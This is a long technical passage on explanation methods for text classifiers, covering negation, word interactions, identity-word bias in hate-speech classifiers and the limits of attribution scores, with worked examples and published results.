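A linear model like LIME's gives the same two scores if it weights the four texts equally. It fits B perfectly, but for A it predicts 0.275 for "not good" instead of 0.10 and accounts for only 63% of the variation in the outputs. A poor fit is therefore a sign that words interact, but a user who sees only the list of words won't notice the poor fit.

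Omission does separate the classifiers here. For A it gives "not" −0.8 and "good" −0.3, while for B it gives −0.45 and +0.05. The score of −0.3 means that deleting "good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, because "not" alone is less negative than "not good". A reader could easily misread it as showing that A treats "good" as a negative word. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with "not interesting", where omission gives "interesting" a negative score.

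Comparing omission scores with Shapley values is more informative than using either alone, because a word's two scores are equal when there are no interactions. For A, each word's omission score is below its Shapley value by 0.35, half the interaction. In a longer text, such a gap would still show that a word interacts with another, but not which one.

### Contrast pairs

Another way to tell A from B is to explain a second text that differs from the first by one word. When the text is just "good", the word's score is +0.40 in A and +0.05 in B. Adding "not" changes that score only in A. In an additive classifier, a word has the same Shapley value in every text, so a change in the value between two texts reveals an interaction that neither explanation could show by itself.

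In *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) reported that LIME gave "not" a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another, although it was explaining the same LSTM. They treated this as instability in LIME that would confuse users. The differing weights can also be accurate, since "not" should raise the probability of "positive" in "not bad" and lower it in "not good". Applying the weight from one sentence to the other would be a mistake.

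Whole sentences make better contrast pairs than fragments, because they leave no holes in the text. A developer can put "not" into one favourable sentence and one unfavourable sentence and compare the effects:

D = [p(not good) − p(good)] − [p(not dull) − p(dull)]

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good" a score of 0.9 and "The film was not good" 0.1, while it gives "The film was dull" 0.1 and "The film was not dull" 0.6. Adding "not" changes the first score by −0.8 and the second by +0.5, so D, the difference between these changes, is −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3. In an additive classifier, "not" changes both scores by the same amount, so D is 0.

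The test needs the unfavourable sentence because Classifier B also gives "not good" a much lower probability than "good", so it would pass a test that used only the favourable one. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) show how differently a real network can treat negated positive words and negated negative words. They combined negation words with words that an LSTM classed as positive. The network labelled 60% of the resulting phrases negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive, so the negation usually changed the label. When they combined negation words with negative words, it labelled 81% of the phrases negative, 18% very negative and only 1% neutral.

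Contrast pairs are limited because someone has to choose the word to change. This is easy for negation but hard when the classifier relies on a combination of words that nobody suspects.

### What word scores show about negation

Arras and colleagues used their phrases to see how words score when a network does respond to negation. They kept the five negation words that worked most reliably ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor") and the 213 phrases that the network labelled negative. They computed scores for the class "negative" with layer-wise relevance propagation. The negation word scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. In phrases like "not very good", the negation averaged 2.74, "very" −0.34 and the positive word −2.00.

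This pattern makes sense to a reader, because the negation counts towards "negative" and the praise counts against it. But classifier B would produce the same signs, so the scores alone do not show an interaction. The choice of words gives stronger evidence, because Arras and colleagues used only negation words that the network labelled neutral on their own. A word that is neutral by itself but outweighs a positive word beside it behaves more like the "not" of classifier A. The developer needs the second test to learn this, because the heat map does not show it.

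Huang and Chan gave an example from language models in which the word scores are less sensible. They marked the top 10% of tokens in a long negative film review. Several methods picked isolated tokens such as "positive" and could miss the phrase that made the review negative. They chose the example to show the strengths of their own method, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Scoring phrases

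If the classifier responds to phrases, one remedy is to score phrases. A hierarchical explanation scores the individual words, then joins them into longer and longer phrases and scores each of those. For classifier A, it could give "not" a score of −0.1, "good" +0.4 and "not good" −0.4. The word scores sum to +0.3, and the interaction between the words accounts for the remaining −0.7. For B, the scores would be −0.45, +0.05 and −0.40, so the word scores sum to the phrase score.

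To obtain such scores from an LSTM, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition. It splits the network's internal state at every step into two parts:

h = β + γ

Here β is what the chosen phrase contributes by itself, and γ is everything that involves other words. An LSTM repeatedly multiplies signals together, and multiplying out the parts shows where words interact:

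(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + (β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂)

The phrase receives only the first product. If the two signals are 2 + 1 and 3 + 4, the result is 21, of which 6 belongs to the phrase and 15 to the rest. The network also passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The method divides the result by averaging over the orders in which the parts could arrive, as Shapley values do. For two parts, the share of y₁ is

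½ [ tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂) ]

The phrase's score is the contribution that its part of the final state makes to the output.

Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with older methods on the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a negative review. The older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, although it was among the most positive words in a simple linear classifier. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

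They then searched a set of short film reviews for phrases that people had labelled the opposite way from the whole review. Each phrase had to make up between one third and two thirds of its review. One negative review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and goes on to complain about her choices. For each method, they compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the share of positive phrases scoring above a cut-off minus the share of negative phrases above it, at the cut-off that makes this difference largest. If 84% of the positive phrases and 10% of the negative ones are above that cut-off, the statistic is 0.74. A value of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means none in the expected direction.

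| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Omission (leave-one-out) | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition, an earlier method for LSTMs | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. Murdoch and colleagues concluded that older methods mix information about the whole review into each part's score.

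That conclusion is fair, but it does not mean the older scores are wrong. A method scores well on the statistic if it recovers what people think of a phrase, and their labels describe the phrase apart from the review. In classifier A, "good" is worth +0.40 by itself and −0.3 next to "not". Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Arras and colleagues raised a related objection, that phrase labels ignore the rest of the sentence and so can be a misleading standard for explanations.

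They also tested contextual decomposition on a task with a known answer, training 50 tiny LSTMs to read a sequence containing two marked numbers and subtract the second from the first. A good explanation should give the first number a score that rises with its value and the second a score that falls as its value rises. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the correlations between score and value were 0.985 and −0.993, close to the ideal of 1 and −1. For contextual decomposition they were −0.26 and −0.50, and it put about half of its attribution on irrelevant positions. Omission reached 0.99 and −0.69 but put only a quarter of its attribution on the two numbers, perhaps because the networks had never seen a sequence with one of them missing.

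All three methods were nearly perfect on addition, where order does not matter. Arras and colleagues suspected that contextual decomposition fails where the curved functions flatten out, because it divides them inaccurately there. The test is artificial, but if a method cannot explain subtraction, the 0.74 is not enough evidence to rely on it for negation.

Jin and colleagues found a further problem in the formula for tanh. The share of y₁ depends on y₂, which comes from the rest of the text, so the phrase's score is not really independent of its context. They proposed to average over contexts instead. A language model replaces the N words around a phrase P with plausible alternatives, and the score is the average drop in the output when the phrase disappears:

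score(P) = average of [ s(new context with P) − s(new context without P) ]

Suppose the language model puts "not" before "good" in 10% of its samples and a neutral word in the rest. For classifier A, the score of "good" is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.33, whether or not the original text contained "not". Jin and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM and to BERT, and it outperformed contextual decomposition in automatic and human evaluations. They also found that it increased people's trust in the classifier, which may not be an advantage in a debugging tool.

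### Scoring interactions

Subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase also gives an interaction score. Murdoch and colleagues calculated these scores for negations in film reviews. The scores from contextual decomposition clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". The two groups' scores overlapped around zero when calculated with omission, so that method missed many of the interactions.

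Other methods score pairs of words, whether or not the words are next to each other. Zhang and colleagues added a term to LIME's linear model for each pair, equal to 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. In their example, "not" and "bad" each have a negative weight, and the pair has a positive one. On book reviews, the average gap between the linear model and the support vector machine it explained fell from 0.026 to 0.006. Some improvement is inevitable when a model gets extra terms, and the gap for a nearest-neighbour classifier fell only from 0.073 to 0.054.

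The Shapley–Taylor index, described in Sarpong and Commey's survey, is a more principled version from game theory. It divides the output among sets of up to k words; when k is 1, it gives ordinary Shapley values. With k = 2, classifier A's explanation of "not good" becomes −0.1 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.7 for the pair. These add up to −0.4, the full change from 0.5 to 0.1. Integrated Hessians do something similar with gradients, measuring how the effect of one input changes as another changes.

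Scoring combinations of words takes more computation and makes the explanation longer. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, while a review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. Even contextual decomposition, which handles one phrase at a time, needs a separate run of the network for every word it scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation scores all the words in one forward and one backward pass.

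Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, noted that existing interaction methods become impractical at about 20 words, and they developed one for texts of about 1,000. Their method relies on the observation that only a few combinations of words matter in most texts. It masks many sets of words and records the classifier's output for each. It designs the masks like an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, so it can work out which combinations changed the output without trying them all.

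One example in the SPEX paper is "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words marked both "never" and "fails" as positive, although "fails" is usually negative. SPEX instead identified the pair as a double negative. The classifier, a version of DistilBERT, clearly used the combination, because masking "never" changed its output from positive to negative. The LSTM that Arras and colleagues examined misclassified a very similar sentence, "it never fails to engage us". Its word scores indicated that it had not taken "never" into account, although it did in "never engages us". DistilBERT therefore handled the double negative correctly and only the single-word explanation was misleading, whereas the LSTM itself made the mistake.

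Kang and colleagues tested SPEX, a method that scores interactions between words. They masked random words and measured how well each method's explanation predicted the classifier's output. On texts too long for other interaction methods, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single words. They also tested it on shorter film reviews by removing the most influential words, and there it did about as well as existing methods that score pairs of words.

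GPT-4o mini failed a modified version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model had to answer true or false and was wrong 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", a shortcut that no single word reveals. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one.

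SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs of the classifier for a long text, several times LIME's default. It can fail if many combinations matter at once, and Kang and colleagues acknowledged that reading through lists of interactions is slow. Attention weights, which the network already computes for pairs of tokens, may be a poor substitute. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interaction values, in a preliminary look at selected sentences.

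### How language models process "not"

All these methods assume that the classifier treats "not good" as a unit. Researchers can check this by looking inside a model. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". They considered two mechanisms. A model could suppress words related to amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal".

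One study traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation. In Llama, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated word within the first few layers. Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation of the two words to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Disabling this attention lowered accuracy on negated prompts, which shows that the model needs it. For "not gas", the output of the middle layers promoted "solid".

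To measure how common this was, the researchers used another language model to search the ten most promoted tokens in each of nine layers for words related to the negated phrase. It found some in more than 80% of the examples. It found words related to the original concept among the most suppressed tokens in just over 30%. With up to 90 tokens to search per example, some matches will be accidental, but the gap suggests that construction plays a larger part than suppression.

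This supports giving the phrase its own entry in an explanation. If a model builds a representation of "not gas", a list that scores "not" and "gas" separately leaves out what drives the answer. The evidence comes from models that complete sentences, so the conclusion may not hold for a small classifier trained on reviews. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) finds that negation is processed mainly in layers four to six of that older model, and reports the same behaviour for "never", "cannot" and "doesn't". Zhou and colleagues did not study forms such as "unhappy" or "seldom".

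They also found that a model can process negation and still get the answer wrong. Six models answered 92% to 97% of ordinary prompts correctly but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, for example by naming a bird when the prompt called for an animal that cannot fly. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the relative probabilities of the two answers in the right direction. Attention in later layers promoted words that usually go with the concept, whether or not the prompt negated it. Disabling that attention from the best layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 51% to 68%.

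Developers who test contrast pairs should therefore compare probabilities as well as labels. A developer who looked only at the labels would conclude that these models often ignore "not", when in fact they use it but something else outweighs it. A single score for "bird" or "fly" would combine the two opposing effects.

### When the relevance check ignores context

A check can score the words of even a perfect explanation in isolation. Nguyen Tung and colleagues themselves used "bank" to show that relatedness depends on context, but TOKI's formulas compare one word with another and have no term for the sentence. Its pool has a single entry for "bank", with one average score for all its uses. Two of its six embedding methods can produce different vectors for a word in different sentences, but the other four cannot and could outvote them. TOWER, the earlier check by Cho and colleagues, also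 compares each word separately with the class name.

The river bank example leads to a false pass, but the same weakness can also make a check reject a sound prediction. Suppose classifier A correctly labels "not good" as negative. The Shapley values for "negative" are +0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". TOWER discards words with negative scores, so only "not" remains, and the prediction fails the check unless "not" is close to "negative" in the embeddings. "Never fails to impress" could cause the opposite problem, because a check would have to accept "fails" as a reason for "positive".

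A phrase-level explanation would help here because it would give the check the phrase "not good", with a score of +0.40 for "negative". The check would then need vectors for phrases. Murdoch and colleagues obtained some from their LSTM. The nearest neighbours of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging", while "never dull" was close to "not bad". But vectors obtained this way come from the classifier under test, which might also place a shortcut close to genuine praise. Vectors from a separate language model would avoid that problem.

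Highlighting phrases instead of single words does not clarify the meaning of "bank" if "river" is several sentences away. Human raters can use the whole text, and in one part of TOKI's benchmark they judged whether the highlighted words appeared in their correct meaning. A developer without raters can test the classifier by editing the text. For example, a classifier might correctly label an article about the cost of flood defences as economics, with "bank" at the top of the explanation. Replacing "river bank" with "riverside" changes neither the subject nor the correct label. If the probability of "economics" drops sharply, the classifier was treating the river bank as a financial one, and the relevance check accepted a bad reason. If the probability hardly moves, either the explanation overstated the word's importance or the other words were enough to support the label.

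## When the classifier itself ignores context

Hate speech detection offers many examples of classifiers that respond to a word whatever the text says about it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The classifier flagged a hateful post about Black people, but also a New York Times sentence about violence between Africans that contained the word "black". (The sentence also contained "hatred", so this example alone does not settle which word was responsible.)

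A classifier can easily learn to flag any text that names a group, because such texts are often labelled as hate speech in the training data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in one common dataset, 85% of the sentences with neutral names for marginalised groups had this label. But hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, so the classifier needs these words to distinguish "I hate women" from "I hate oranges". A high score for "women" is therefore compatible with both a good classifier and a bad one.

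### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, proposed giving each word two scores. Necessity is how often the prediction changes when something else replaces the word. Sufficiency is how often the word keeps the prediction in place when something else replaces the rest of the text. The formal definitions are

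necessity = P( f(c with i ← a′) = y′ | cᵢ = a, f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with i ← a) = y | cᵢ = a′, f(c) = y′ )

Here a is the word at position i, a′ is a replacement, y is the predicted class and y′ is the other class. The text c is a random variation on the original. The first formula takes variations that contain the word and that the classifier flags, and asks how many it stops flagging once the word is gone. The second takes variations without the word that the classifier does not flag, and asks how many it flags once the word is there. (The sufficiency score in deletion tests, by contrast, is a drop in probability, so lower is better there.)

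Consider four simple rules that all flag "I hate women". Suppose that every replacement is neutral and that, for sufficiency, only "women" remains:

| The rule flags a text if it | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" | Shapley value of "women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| names a group and is hostile | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| names a group or is hostile | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| names a group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is hostile | 0 | 0 | 0 |

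Only the first rule is close to a definition of hate speech. The second also flags "I live with two women" and complaints about cauliflower, yet both rules produce the same Shapley values. Omission separates those two rules, but it measures only necessity, so it gives "women" a score of 1 under both the first rule and the third. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) combines necessity and sufficiency in a single probability, which makes words easier to rank but loses the distinction between the two that matters here.

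### Replacing words with neutral text

To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues masked random sets of words and filled the gaps using a version of GPT-2 that can put one to seven tokens into each gap. For "I hate women", it produced replacements such as "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying". They had first tried BERT, but it kept producing the same few common words.

The infilling model was trained only on texts that people had labelled harmless, about 130,000 from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. A model trained on all the data might complete a sentence about Muslims with an insult. A good classifier would rightly flag the result, and the word "Muslims" would then seem sufficient for the flag, although the insult caused it.

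Each word's necessity is a weighted average over the texts in which the model replaced it. A text with k replaced words has a weight proportional to 1/k, because any of the k changes could have altered the prediction. Sufficiency is averaged over the texts that keep the word, with a weight of 1/(n − k), where n is the length of the text. A text that keeps only that word therefore counts most. The program then subtracts a baseline prediction. It does not check the formulas' conditions on f(c), which would take many more samples.

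With this weighting, even a good classifier will have a nonzero sufficiency for "women", because some of the samples also keep "hate". A score of 0.2 or 0.3 therefore doesn't indicate a fault.

### Two kinds of false positive

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, known by the names of their first authors. For each dataset, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other learned to detect abuse in general, which need not target a group. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a published suite of short sentences built from templates. The researchers calculated necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims, such as "[GROUP] are disgusting", using only those that the classifier flagged. They then measured how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I love [GROUP]":

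| Training data and label | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: wrongly flagged | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
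| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

High sufficiency goes with many false positives of this kind. Five of the six classifiers flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and in all five the word "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.74 or more. The match is not exact, since similar sufficiencies of 0.71 for "women" and 0.74 for "Muslims" went with error rates of 36% and 78%.

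Low necessity should predict a different mistake, flagging hostile text that targets no protected group. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest average necessity across the two groups. It flagged 72% of the insults aimed at individuals, 45% of those aimed at groups such as artists or capitalists, and 37% of the complaints about objects such as cauliflower. An abuse classifier should flag insults to individuals, but not complaints about objects. The classifier trained on Vidgen's hate labels had the highest necessity. It flagged 2% of the insults to unprotected groups and none of the insults to individuals or complaints about objects.

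Between these extremes, necessity is less informative. The abuse classifiers trained on Davidson's and Vidgen's data had almost the same necessity scores, but one flagged 28% of the insults to individuals and the other 61%.

Balkır and colleagues also calculated SHAP and LIME scores for the identity words. The SHAP scores for "Muslims" were similar in Founta's abuse classifier (0.39) and Davidson's (0.37), although the first wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the second 22%. The word's sufficiency scores differed more, at 0.82 and 0.41. Its LIME score was about zero in Davidson's hate classifier, which also had an error rate of 78%.

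SHAP was still fairly informative. Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, its published averages correlate at about 0.76 with the rate of wrongly flagged sentences, compared with 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.62 for LIME. Twelve averages from single training runs are not much evidence, but they fit the argument that a single score mixes two quantities, only one of which predicts this error.

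Filling the gaps with fluent text may not be essential. When Balkır and colleagues used BERT's mask symbol instead, the sufficiency scores hardly changed. Most necessity scores fell, but the overall pattern was the same.

### Using explanations to reduce the fault

Kennedy and colleagues used explanations to find this fault and to correct it. They began with 25 identity words that had large weights in a simple linear classifier. To see whether BERT relied on them too, they used Jin and colleagues' method, which averages a phrase's effect over many contexts. They then averaged each word's score over the test posts. "Jews", "Islam", "Muslim" and "Mexican" were among the 20 highest-scoring words, alongside slurs.

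To measure the problem, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained these words and presumably no hate speech outside quotations. BERT flagged 22% of them.

They then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification error, φ(w) is the explanation score of an identity word in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ averages over contexts, the penalty discourages reactions to the word that don't depend on its context, but leaves some room for reactions to particular combinations of words. The classifier couldn't react to those combinations if the identity words were deleted from all texts.

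The table gives results for the Gab posts in percent. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, and news accuracy is the share of articles it did not flag. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*, and the last two columns give their results.

| Method | Recall | News accuracy | Recall, repeated | News accuracy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
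| BERT | 66.8 | 77.8 | 57.7 | 70.5 |
| Identity words deleted | 60.1 | 89.8 | 56.0 | 84.4 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original experiment, the strong penalty protected the news articles from false flags as well as deletion did and caught more hate speech, though it also flagged more harmless Gab posts than plain BERT. The results were weaker when Purohit and colleagues repeated the experiment. The weak penalty improved news accuracy by four points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. For classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original experiment but lowered it slightly in the repetition, from 91.9% to 90.9%.

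After training with the penalty, identity words fell in the ranking and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. The fall is weak evidence that the classifier was fixed, because training had pushed down those same scores. The news articles are a better test because the penalty does not act on them directly.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods. For each comment, they compared the identity word's score with the change in the classifier's probability when they swapped the group for another. Scores based on omitting the word or on the length of gradient-based vectors best indicated which predictions would change. Both still worked after the classifier was trained with a penalty on identity words, but attention weights became much less informative, especially if the penalty had used attention.

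Penalties also reduced differences in error rates between groups, most consistently for missed hate speech. But when Wang and colleagues used explanations to choose the fairest of several classifiers, no explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping group names in a validation set and measuring the change. A developer who already has a list of identity words should probably start with the swap. Explanations are more useful for finding which words belong on the list.

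### Moderation services and language models

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues looked for the same fault in five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective). They replaced the names of marginalised groups with those of dominant ones and compared the scores. For most marginalised groups, the original text received a higher hate score. The gap was widest for LGBTQIA+ people and small for women and Black people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

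They also ran SHAP on the services' mistakes and classified a sample of 928 false positives by hand. Neutral sentences in which only the group's name stood out made up 15% to 27% of the false positives for four services and 6% for Perspective. The coders used the SHAP scores to assign this category, so the shares are only as reliable as SHAP, but the swaps also suggest that the services rely on identity words. This reliance also leads to missed hate. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, which often names no group directly, the services missed 33% to 75% of the hateful texts.

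Classifiers can also overreact to words other than the names of groups. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming platform Twitch, reports that nearly 73% of the false positives from one dataset contained profanity. The audit suggests that the filter may rely too much on swear words. But the dataset contains many of them, so the percentage would have to be compared with the share of profanity among the harmless texts that the filter let through.

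Language models do much better on harmless mentions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only templates that exist for all seven groups, most such differences between groups disappeared.

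The models still depended on identity words in a different way, with error rates that varied by the group named. Wang and Song compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the version about women. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

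All four models also made a mistake that resembles low necessity. Of the 26 sentences they all got wrong, 24 were insults to individuals or attacks on unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these as harmless because they attack no protected group, but many moderators would want to remove them.

These results may overstate how well classifiers handle context, because HateCheck has been public since 2021 and its sentences are short and clear. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that the classifiers it tested on real tweets still confused quoting or mentioning hate with expressing it.

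### Why a relevance check can miss the fault

Identity words are related in meaning to hate speech, just as "never" is to "contradiction", so they too can be shortcuts that pass a relevance check. In the sentence "These Muslims disgust me so much", Balkır and colleagues found that "Muslims" had a necessity and a sufficiency of 1 for the classifier trained on Founta's hate labels, while "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.2. An accurate explanation would therefore attribute the prediction mostly to "Muslims". The prediction could well pass a check that compares words with the class name, even though the same classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims.

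TOKI, the check by Nguyen Tung and colleagues, would not detect the bad rule from those harmless sentences either, because it examines only correct predictions and flagging a harmless sentence is a mistake. It therefore examines the classifier only where the bad rule happens to give the right answer.

Programming the check to reject identity words would be no better. The classifier with the fewest false alarms about unprotected targets had a necessity of at least 0.96 for these words, as a hate speech classifier should. High sufficiency, rather than high necessity, makes a prediction suspect. A developer can test for it without an infilling model by putting the word into a few dozen neutral sentences and counting how many the classifier flags.

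The acceptable count depends on the word. Wang and colleagues left slurs out of their list of identity words because a slur can reasonably be direct evidence of toxicity. GLM's errors on reclaimed slurs show that even slurs are not always evidence of toxicity.

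## From one explanation to a general claim about the classifier

An explanation covers one prediction, but developers usually want to know something broader, such as whether a hate speech classifier overreacts to "Muslims" in whatever texts it may receive. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, separated local explanation methods, which address a single prediction, from global ones, which address how a model classifies any document. Claims differ in the same way. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers, they could be:

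- A local claim: deleting "Posting" from this post lowers the probability of "atheism".
- A global claim: deleting "Posting" lowers that probability in most of the posts that contain it.
- A claim about training: classifiers trained on these posts learn to rely on "Posting".

A faithful explanation of the prediction for one post supports the local claim but is only one data point for the global claim. Since 78% of the training texts lacked "Posting", the chance that ten randomly drawn posts would all lack it is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. For a shortcut word that occurs in 1% of texts, that chance is about 90%. Supporting the claim about training requires a sample of classifiers as well as texts.

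Reading more explanations would solve the sampling problem. It would not help if classifiers that behave differently could receive the same scores.

### Different classifiers with the same explanation

The two classifiers in the earlier "not good" example had the same Shapley values although only one of them had learned about negation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline:

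Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline can be a single input, as in integrated gradients, or a set of inputs, such as the training data in SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the inputs have separate effects, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), it gives input j the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and researchers often give this as a reason to prefer them.

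Suppose a developer sees only the scores and wants to know whether the output rises or falls when input j increases a little. More generally, the developer has to decide between two possible behaviours of f in a neighbourhood of the present value. Let a be the probability of recognising the first behaviour in the worst case, taken over all the functions that behave that way, and let b be the same for the second. According to the theorem,

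a + b ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a = b = ½ and already reaches 1.

Three invented functions of a single input show why. The baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and the functions run in straight lines between the values in the table:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
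| G | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

With one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. F and G have the same score, but near 1, increasing the input raises F's output and lowers G's. F and H are identical between 0.8 and 1.2, but their scores have opposite signs. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing the input raises the output, and for the same reason, a score of zero doesn't show that the input has no effect.

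The proof extends this to many inputs by using a function that depends only on input j. By linearity, its score for j is the same as in the case of one input, and all the other scores are zero. Whatever the function does near x, raising or lowering its output further away can shift its average over the baseline enough to produce any chosen score. Two functions with opposite behaviour near x can therefore receive exactly the same list of scores. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike, so the more often it is right about one, the more often it is wrong about the other.

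This construction requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise there would be nothing to adjust. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain functions that combine any chosen behaviour near x with linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models aren't rich enough, and for them the scores do reveal the behaviour.

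The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, but a word is either present or absent. It does apply to integrated gradients on word embeddings, where a small shift might stand for replacing a word with a close synonym. Bilodeau and colleagues extended the result to groups of inputs, such as all the components of one embedding. For deletions, the formula for Shapley values leads to a similar conclusion. In a text of n words, the effect of deleting one word from the full text has a weight of 1/n in that word's Shapley value, or 0.5% for a 200-word review. The remaining weight is on the effects of deleting the word from texts already missing other words. If the classifier's raw scores on those texts could be anything, the same Shapley value would be compatible with any effect of deleting the word from the full text.

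Bilodeau and colleagues gave two reasons to think the problem extends beyond the worst case described by a and b to the networks developers get from ordinary training. First, they calculated how often the sign of the score disagrees with the slope for the simple functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for a certain range of baselines, the two disagree in more than a quarter of cases. Second, they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks each. They moved one input at a time within 10% of its range and used the scores to predict how the output would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did so on images.

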